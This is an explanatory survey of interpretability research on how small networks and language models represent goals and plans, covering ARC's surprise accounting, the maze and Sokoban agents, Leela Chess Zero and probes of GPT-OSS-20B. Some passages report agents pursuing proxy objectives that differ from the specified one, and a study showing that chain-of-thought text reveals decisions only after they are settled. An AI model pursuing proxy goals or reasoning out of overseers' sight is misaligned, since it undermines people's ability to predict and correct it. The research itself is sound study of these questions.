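total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts every fact it relies on that could have been otherwise. If these facts weren't counted, a researcher could explain anything by listing everything the network does.

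ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed into both the top half and the bottom half of the circuit, and a final gate combines the two results. The output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Someone with no explanation would find each of these outputs as surprising as the result of a coin toss.

| What the researcher has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
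|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half has an OR as its counterpart in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, these observations show that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates hardly reduces the total by itself, but the explanation is incomplete without it.

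ARC calls an understanding of a network full when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of 2⁴⁰ candidates takes roughly 40 bits of optimisation. If training did about that much selecting, an explanation with a total surprise of 40 bits would count as full, because the selection accounts for all of the surprise.

Researchers can use this to choose between rival explanations, since the one with the lower total is better. By this measure, a list of memorised answers is an acceptable explanation only when nothing shorter exists. But the totals depend on assumptions. Counting one bit for noticing an OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely beforehand, and researchers rarely know exactly how much selection a training run performed.

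### Ten parameters

ARC has spent most of its effort on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Such a network reads the numbers one at a time and keeps a running state *h*, which is a list of *d* activations. For a sequence *x*₀, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, it computes

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_rec hₜ + W_in xₜ)

scores = W_out hₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. W_in, W_rec and W_out are tables of weights with *d*, *d* × *d* and *n* × *d* entries. The network returns one score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

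These networks perform a task, but they are not agents, because they do not choose among actions over time and their outputs do not affect their next inputs. They are indirectly relevant to goal pursuit because they show how hard it is to explain a trained network completely, even when researchers know what it is supposed to compute.

The smallest has two activations and reads two numbers, which gives it 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. Its task amounts to pointing to the smaller number. After analysing the trained network, ARC built a simpler version by hand. This version is always right, and every weight in it is +1 or −1:

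W_in = (+1, −1), W_rec = (−1, +1; +1, −1), W_out = (+1, −1; −1, +1)

When the hand-built network is given 3 and then 5, its state after the first number is (3, 0). At the next step, W_rec turns this into (−3, 3), and the new input adds (5, −5). The sum is (2, −2), which ReLU changes to (2, 0). The scores are then 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. For any two numbers, the scores are *x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁.

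The trained network's weights have the same signs as these but not the same sizes, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs. To explain that figure, ARC used the fact that a network built with ReLU is linear in pieces. Picture every pair of inputs as a point on a plane. The plane divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the second position's score minus the first's is

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

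where a₀ and a₁ are positive and stay the same throughout the wedge. The network is right if *D* is positive when *x*₀ is larger and negative when *x*₁ is.

In four of the wedges, the same number is always the larger one, and checking which coefficient is bigger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two wedges straddle the line where *x*₀ = *x*₁. There the coefficients need to be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2¹¹. The slight mismatch tilts the network's dividing line away from the true one. The sliver between the two lines covers about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close as ARC did with a handful of calculations.

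For this explanation, ARC counted 14 bits of surprise for the signs of all ten parameters and for whether each of the four entries of W_rec was larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value. The comparisons in four wedges added another 4 bits. The two near-equalities were much less likely to happen by chance and added 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. ARC thinks it plausible that training did about this much selecting, because it probably had to push those coefficients together, and so regards the network as fully understood.

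### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking one wedge at a time soon becomes impractical as networks grow. The documentation of *candle-mi*, a software library with tools for analysing these networks, gives an upper limit of 2 to the power of (activations × steps) for the number of linear pieces. The limit is 16 for the smallest network, 4,096 for one with four activations that reads three numbers, and 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, for one with 16 activations that reads ten.

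The network with four activations has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC shortened its analysis by exploiting approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. It also used what it learned to build by hand a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

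The network with 16 activations has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC does not fully understand it despite substantial effort. ARC has approximate formulas for five of the 16 neurons, which it numbers 0 to 15. The table describes what each of the five computes and gives the formulas' values after the network has read 3, 7, 5 and 2. Each maximum also includes zero, which does not change the values here.

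| Neuron | What it approximately computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number so far, leaving out the latest | 7 |
| 4 | How far the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| 6 | The same, but leaving out the number one before the latest | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| 1 | The same, but leaving out the number two before the latest | 5 − 2 = 3 |

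Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest number. Here neuron 1 leaves out the 7 and its value is 2 lower than neuron 7's, so the 7 was the largest number and the second largest is 2 smaller. ARC built a network by hand that computes a maximum of this kind for all ten positions, and it is right 99% of the time.

The network ARC designed solves the task well, but it does not explain how the trained network works. It needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. It is also more accurate than the trained network, so it cannot account for that network's mistakes.

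The five formulas were relatively easy to find because those neurons have few strong connections. Most of the other 11 neurons are much more densely connected. The formulas are only approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC has not worked out how these errors build up, so it cannot use what it knows to estimate the 95.3% well. It has issued a public challenge to match sampling on this network, and says it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

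### Later attempts

In the online discussion of *AlgZoo*, one reader modelled what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 each receive from the previous state as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The model accounted for 99.2% of the variance in those signals, though nearer 95% in some subsets. It agrees with ARC's account of neurons 1, 6 and 7, which uses maxima that leave out one number. Such a maximum equals the second-largest number if the one left out was the largest, and the overall largest otherwise. The reader's addition to ARC's account was neuron 8. How the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position remained unexplained.

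Another reader, Martin Keane, looked at the network as a whole. Switching off almost any part badly damaged its accuracy, so an explanation could leave out few parts. Keane found that the network's state follows a spiral as it processes its input, and the angle of the spiral carries information about position. A shift about a quarter of the size helps distinguish the largest number from the second largest.

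ARC asked whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step when the input contains just two important numbers. Given that, the later steps reduce to a single linear operation for each pair of positions, which standard methods can analyse.

This is closer to what ARC wants, but neither reader derived the 95.3% from the weights. Keane also found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when every input except the largest two is set to zero. The mistakes must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane's two-number calculation leaves those out, so it cannot explain the network's mistakes on ordinary inputs.

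ARC has turned to networks with random weights, hoping to master these first and then update its methods with each step of training. When it announced a 2026 contest to improve on its methods, ARC reported that its existing ones beat sampling on wide random networks but break down as the number of layers grows. Random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step as the second-largest networks do, are still an open problem, and ARC expects them to be much harder.

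### Is the bar too high?

One objection is that nobody needs to understand a network this thoroughly. Mini and colleagues redirected the maze agent without a full account of its computation. Engineers rely on many things they cannot fully explain, and a developer who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous goal does not need to count the model's bits of surprise.

ARC accepts part of this. It focuses on matching sampling, which it considers easier than full understanding, and expects that even partial success could be useful in practice. Its main example is estimating the probability of events too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the risk by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each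 one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC also notes that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should expect to understand these networks along the way. This is a good argument against complacency about complete explanations, but it applies less to researchers with narrower aims, who might find and verify the part of a model that represents a particular goal without understanding most of the model. The 432-parameter network does show a risk of such partial understanding, because the neurons that were easiest to explain did not account for its errors.

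ARC's standard also differs from what most interpretability researchers want because it does not require anyone to understand the network. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, so long as an algorithm can use it to produce accurate estimates. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". For the maze agent, success would mean calculating from the weights how often it goes to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. This would predict the agent's behaviour in mazes nobody had tested it in, but it might not describe the agent's goal.

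## How do small networks pursue goals in mazes and puzzles?

Most researchers who study agents attempt an easier task than ARC's. They look for the part of a network that represents a goal or a plan, change it, and check whether the agent's behavior changes. Mazes and board games suit this work because they offer few possible goals, and researchers can easily see which one the agent is pursuing.

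### The maze network and its cheese channels

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the maze agent, which differed only in where the cheese appeared during training. For the first version it was always in the top-right square, for the second it was somewhere in the top-right two-by-two block, and so on. Each version trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth version, which has 3.5 million parameters and eleven channels that track the cheese's location.

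Mini and colleagues redirected the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. They picked that value by trying several on one maze, but the edit often worked in other mazes too.

The edited agent still behaved like the original. When the researchers copied in the eleven channels' activations from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to where that cheese had been. It ignored the location if the copied activations came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

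This suggests that the channels mainly record where the cheese is, and that something else in the network determines whether the agent pursues it. The channels still count as a goal representation, but editing them may be closer to giving the agent a false belief than a new goal. Similarly, lying to a hungry person about where the food is can send them to the wrong room without changing what they want.

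Mini and colleagues tested how well their edits steered the agent by removing the cheese from the mazes, so that it would not also attract the agent, and targeting each open square in turn. Editing channel 55 scored 0.647, and editing all eleven channels scored 0.695. These scores are average probabilities of taking each correct step, not success rates. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would follow a ten-step route without deviating only 2.6% of the time, although it could make a wrong move and still arrive.

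The edits only partly controlled where the agent went, for at least two reasons. The agent still tended to head for the top-right corner, so it was easier to steer to squares near its route there than to squares far from it. The edits also didn't change the parts of the network outside the eleven channels that contribute to cheese-seeking.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations, or subtract from them, to shift its behaviour. Mini and colleagues computed one for cheese by running the network twice on the same maze, with the agent at its starting square both times:

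v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)

Here A is the full set of 32,768 activations in the layer that contains the eleven channels. Wherever the cheese makes no difference to the network, v is zero. The researchers then let the agent walk through the maze, and at every step they replaced its activations with

A′ = A + αv

where α sets the strength and direction of the change. If α is −1 and the agent is still at the start, A′ works out as exactly A(without cheese), so the rest of the network receives what it would have received in an empty maze. Once the agent moves, A changes but v does not, and the cancellation becomes approximate.

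In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese where the routes split. A vector from one maze could also work in another. But adding the vector did not make the agent any more drawn to cheese. This is easier to explain if the vector carries the information that cheese is present than if it measures how much the agent is drawn to cheese, because the network already has that information when there is cheese in the maze.

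The researchers made a second vector by comparing a maze with an altered version in which the open path reached further up. Adding this vector made the agent go to the top-right corner more often, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. The researchers could therefore steer the agent towards the corner without having found the mechanism that normally takes it there.

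### An agent with several things to collect

The maze agent has only one object to find. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, by researchers at the University of Cape Town, studies how an agent chooses among several. The researchers trained a smaller variant of the maze network to play Heist, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Even in a maze with no locks, where it could go straight to any of the four objects, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

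In the network's first layer, some channels responded to one specific object, such as the blue key. In later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects at different levels. Strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had something to do, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. When the researchers set those values to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent entered the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others.

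The researchers could also redirect the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 made it collect the green key first in 94% of trials, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in only 52%. This gave much more precise control than steering vectors such as the cheese vector. However, they could not tell in advance which number would select which object, and they are not sure that the edit acts through the mechanism the network normally uses.

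Heist and the maze are games from the same family, and the agents trained on them have similar networks, but those networks store targets differently. So results from one agent may be a poor guide to another. *Searching for Goals* studied a small agent in an open-ended toy world. The experimenter could partly redirect the agent's goal-directed reflexes, but found no long-range reasoning about goals.

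### Does the Sokoban agent plan?

A maze agent can do well by reacting to what is in front of it. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a type of network that learns to play Sokoban well from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game's rules or search procedure. The network has three layers, each with 32 channels that map onto the board, and it runs through all three layers three times before every move. Its channels keep their values from one move to the next, so a plan can persist.

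The DRC behaves like a planner. For example, its success rate rises by 4.7% if it sees the opening position ten times before it has to move. But an agent relying on a large collection of learned tricks might also benefit from extra time, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals. They counted the agent as planning if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and chose its moves accordingly.

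They guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about every square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. To see whether the network represented the answers, they trained linear probes. A linear probe takes the activations at one square, *g*₁ to *g*₃₂, and computes a score for each answer *k*:

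scoreₖ = wₖ · g = wₖ,₁g₁ + wₖ,₂g₂ + … + wₖ,₃₂g₃₂

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. Training sets the weights *w*, 32 for each of the five answers, or 160 in total. A probe this small can do little to solve the puzzle by itself. Similar probes did far worse when they were given the picture of the board instead of the network's activations. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input barely helped, so the network seems to store information about what will happen at each square in the activations for that square.

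The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for its first five steps, the predictions matched its later behaviour better with each pass through the network.

To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed the activations at chosen squares by adding a probe's own weights:

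g′ = g + wₖ

Adding the probe's weights for answer *k*, wₖ, to the agent's activations raises the score for that answer by wₖ · wₖ, which is always positive. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with untrained probes.

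| Layer edited | Agent takes the longer walk | Same, untrained probe | Box takes the longer route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans, but the levels were easy. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that most of them do not require long-term planning, and tests its own probes on hard levels. The edits also changed only the agent's route, and the agent still put every box on a target. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover the planning result.

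### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to explain how a DRC network builds its plans. Their network has a little over a million parameters, most of them in the final block that turns the channels into a move. They examined each of its 96 channels and could interpret many of them directly. For example, if a "box right" channel has a high value at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square.

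| What the channels hold | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No pattern that the researchers could identify | 21 |

The 59 channels that hold future moves are called "path channels". To check that the plan was stored there, the researchers wiped the channels' memory before each move, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current position. Wiping the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

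Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps further ahead. Having both matters when two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, because the long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. The second push then moves to the short-term channel.

Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than using probes did. Edits meant to make the agent choose a different move worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 82.5% with a box probe. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% with channels and 20.7% with a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes put some of their weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

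### How a plan grows, on a small board

The network builds its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a new value for each square from the old values at that square and its neighbours. A simple board shows how they work. A box stands in the top-left corner of a three-by-three area with a wall in the middle, and the target is at the bottom right. There is open floor all around, so the agent can get behind the box. The box can reach the target in four pushes, either down and then right or right and then down. Before the network has chosen, an idealised version of its path channels would look like this:

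| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Box: down, right | right | down |
| **Row 2** | down | Wall | down |
| **Row 3** | right | right | Target |

The plan starts at both the box and the target. One set of kernels responds to the picture of the board and puts positive values in the "down" and "right" channels at the box. It also marks the squares from which a box could enter the target, which are row 3, column 2 (for a push to the right) and row 2, column 3 (for a push down).

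A second set of kernels then extends each piece one square at a time. "Down" at the box spreads forwards to row 2, column 1, and "right" at row 3, column 2 spreads backwards to row 3, column 1. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the plan turn corners. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight. Negative contributions at walls and targets keep the plan from running past them. After a few repetitions, the pieces from the box meet the pieces from the target and both routes are complete.

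The network now has to choose, because "down" and "right" are both active at the box. Each of these channels strengthens itself and weakens the other. With made-up weights, the rule might be

new down = 1.5 × down − 0.5 × right

new right = 1.5 × right − 0.5 × down

If "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.50, they become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. The gap doubles every round, and one more round pushes "right" below zero, so a small initial advantage is enough to determine which direction wins.

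Taufeeque and colleagues watched the real network make a choice of this kind between two equally good routes. Both were visible early in the first step, and by the end of the second step the network had settled on going down first. It chose down because the weights through which "down" strengthens itself are slightly larger. When they set the weights between the two competing channels to zero in another level, both routes stayed active.

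With a second wall at row 3, column 1, going down first leads to a dead end, but the kernels may already have started on that route. The network produces a negative value at the wall, and the same kernels that spread positive values backwards along a route spread this negative value to row 2 and then to the box. There it weakens "down" and allows "right" to become the stronger option, so the network doesn't need a separate procedure for abandoning a bad plan.

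The researchers tested this by forcing the negative values at obstacles to be positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

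### What the Sokoban network is after

The training program gave a reward of 10 for solving a level and subtracted 0.1 for every step, so the specified objective favours short solutions. The path channels do not record a route's length, but the network still usually chooses short routes because it extends routes a few squares at a time and completes short ones sooner.

To test whether the network prefers the shortest route or the one it finishes planning first, Taufeeque and colleagues loaded it with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. So it favours whichever workable plan it completes first, which in ordinary play is nearly always the short one. As in CoinRun, the network follows a stand-in that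 matches the specified objective in training but departs from it elsewhere, though here the difference is harmless. The researchers knew how to look for this difference because they understood the mechanism.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as the first clear example of an agent that is a mesa-optimiser, a system that searches internally for whatever scores well on an objective it represents. The network does build alternative routes and select among them, but it is more debatable whether it represents an objective. They treat the strength of the path activations as a learned measure of value, but those activations also represent the plan, and the network has no obvious separate part that scores plans.

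Their explanation passed a practical test. The network was trained on small boards and failed on much larger ones, and the researchers saw that its activations faded before a long plan was complete. Multiplying the relevant kernels by 1.2 fixed this. The original network could not solve a zigzag level on boards larger than 15 by 15, but the modified one solved it on boards up to 25 by 25. The researchers also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other independently trained networks.

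The researchers have not labeled 21 of the channels, and they do not know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. They have also studied only one type of network playing one game.

### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers trained both of these agents mainly to study them. Leela Chess Zero, by contrast, was built to win, and it is the strongest chess program based on a neural network. In normal use, a separate search program uses the network to explore possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network looks ahead by itself when the search program is removed. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, and it plays very well even when it processes each position only once.

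Many good chess moves require no look-ahead, so the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that the network they were studying solved and a weaker version did not. Each of these puzzles has one winning line. If each player's turn counts as a move, the third move in that line is the one the player will make after the opponent's reply.

The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. For every puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered position that changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time, and measured how much this reduced the log-odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that move.

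At one layer, interfering with information about the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. That square would matter only two moves later. The average fall was 0.55 for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been altered.

Researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's through a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network. Setting that number to zero cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network.

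Jenner and colleagues did not work out how the network looks ahead, and they followed only the winning line, which left open whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good lines, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh close to the limit.

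But the mechanism varies with the position. The component that carries information backwards matters most when the opponent replies by capturing the piece that has just moved. It matters much less in several other kinds of puzzle, and in some no single component of this type stands out. Leela therefore looks ahead through several partly different processes.

### When the network finds a move and does not play it

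A later test raises a more serious problem for predicting behaviour from mechanisms. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied Leela's final read-out to the activations of its earlier layers to see what move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the full network played a different one, sometimes passing over an immediate checkmate.

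Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 puzzles the network failed to solve and found that look-ahead still worked much as usual. The third move's destination still had an outsized effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the failed puzzles this output rated the correct move above the one the network played.

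The errors suggested a different cause. In 87.3% of the puzzles the winning line involved giving up material, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The last few layers shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers used a steering vector to make the network less responsive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

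Leela's developers did not ask for this caution. They trained the network to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. Playing safe is presumably a good habit in most games, but the network also does it in positions where it is a mistake. Researchers still don't know how the network implements this habit.

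Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and concluded that Leela would play the winning moves it computes would have been wrong about all of these puzzles. Similarly, the maze agent's cheese channels work normally while the agent walks to the corner. Other mechanisms may override one that serves a goal, so researchers also need to know which mechanisms determine what the network does.

### How far each case got

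| | Maze agent | Sokoban agent | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | 3.5 million | Over 1 million | 109 million |
| **Prediction** | 82.4% of choices between cheese and corner, from distances alone | Much of the coming route, from the path channels | The third move in most puzzles it solves, but look-ahead alone does not settle what it plays |
| **Location** | The cheese, but not the corner | Targets and planned moves | Future moves |
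| **Redirection** | Partial, and better for squares near the route to the corner | Reliable for routes; nobody changed the goal | Less caution; nobody changed the goal |
| **Explanation** | Small part | Large part | Small part |

The Sokoban agent is the only one of the three for which researchers can describe most of the steps from input to action. Its smaller size can explain at most part of this, since the maze network is only a few times larger. The Sokoban network reuses the same kernels at every square and on every pass, so understanding a few kinds of kernel explains much of what it does. It also stores its plan as a map that people can read.

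The work still took a long time. Mini and colleagues published their analysis two years after Langosco and colleagues described the maze agent. The account of how a DRC network builds its plans came six years after the first DRC networks, although the network it examined was only about a year old. Jenner and colleagues chose the strongest Leela network that its developers officially supported when they began their research, but stronger ones had replaced it by the time they published.

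In each case, the researchers also started with knowledge they would not have about a more general system. They knew that the Sokoban agent was trying to put boxes on targets and that Leela was trying to win, and they had already seen the maze agent walk to the corner. They therefore knew which channels to look for, which probes to train and which edits to try. None of these studies discovered an agent's unknown goal from the network alone.

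## What plans and goals have been found inside language models?

The maze agent had only a few possible goals, but a language model can take on a new one with every prompt. Researchers looking for goals inside a language model therefore usually give it one as an instruction, then look for traces of that instruction in its activations.

### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to download. They asked it to reach a goal square on a text grid by the shortest route, giving one move at a time. Before each move, the model wrote out some reasoning, known as its chain of thought. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six densities of walls, from open floor to a maze with no loops. The researchers made ten grids of each kind and ran the model ten times on each. Because the model was shown the whole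 grid and each move had a predictable result, a standard search algorithm could work out the best moves to compare with the model's.

The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring the grids did not significantly affect its performance.

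The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Few of its moves in these grids were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key, whereas a random move on open floor would do so at most half the time. In another test, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked it up in 67% of runs.

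Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the prompt did not fully suppress this association.

### Reading the map and the plan

To see what the model represented before and after it reasoned, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning, just before the move.

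| What the probe predicted | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square contains | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower |

Before the model reasoned, its activations contained a rough map of the grid. The probe recognised the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. It was much worse at finding walls. After the model reasoned, the map was harder to recover from the activations, but the next move was easier to recover.

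The probes did better than guessing, which would get one move right 25% of the time and five in a row 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain information about the coming route. But guessing is a weak comparison, because routes often continue in the same direction and a probe that detected only that the goal was somewhere to the right would beat it. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the probes were not solving the grids themselves.

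Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal map of the grid. They worked out the best moves on the map that the probe recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on that map. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This conclusion is plausible, but some of the same data count against it. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the recovered one. If the model were acting on the recovered grid, that grid should have predicted its moves better than the real one did. The researchers think the mismatch may arise because they reduced a blurred goal to a single square. Allowing several candidate squares improved the match, but it also gave each move more chances to count as correct.

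Probes alone cannot settle this, and the researchers' edits helped little. None of their 456 single-layer edits changed a move. They also replaced the activations for the grid's squares in every layer, but that is close to showing the model a different grid.

### When the model settles on a move

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted the same model's chain of thought at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. On average, the model gave its eventual move a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its favoured move changed six times on average and typically stopped changing about halfway through.

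When the text announced a choice, the forced choice had almost always settled earlier. The median lead was 523 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. Someone reading the chain of thought would therefore learn of the decision well after the model could have acted on it.

The written reasoning still strongly influenced the model's choice of move. When the researchers pasted in reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it would otherwise have made 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct always changed the preferred move when the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and changed it 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more.

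Editing activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all of a layer's activations for the last dozen tokens of reasoning worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information they tried to edit. The model also still had access to the rest of its reasoning, which could explain why such local edits had little effect.

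### Tracing a rhyme back to its plan

A probe finds only what researchers train it to find, whereas an attribution graph starts from something the model wrote and traces back through the computation that produced it. Anthropic's researchers introduced this method in *Circuit Tracing*. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), they applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

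Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the model using units that are easier to interpret. In its simplest form, a transcoder computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here *h* is the list of activations entering that part of the model, and *h′* is the transcoder's approximation of what comes out. The list *z* in between is very long, but training keeps nearly all its entries at zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Lindsey and colleagues used a more elaborate version with 30 million features.

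Each node in the graph is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature directly raises another's activation. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, arrows led from Dallas features to Texas features, and from the Texas and "capital" features to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

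A transcoder is only an approximation, so the graph also has entries for its errors, which nobody can interpret. The graph does not explain why the model has the attention patterns it does, and these patterns determine how information moves between positions in the text. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

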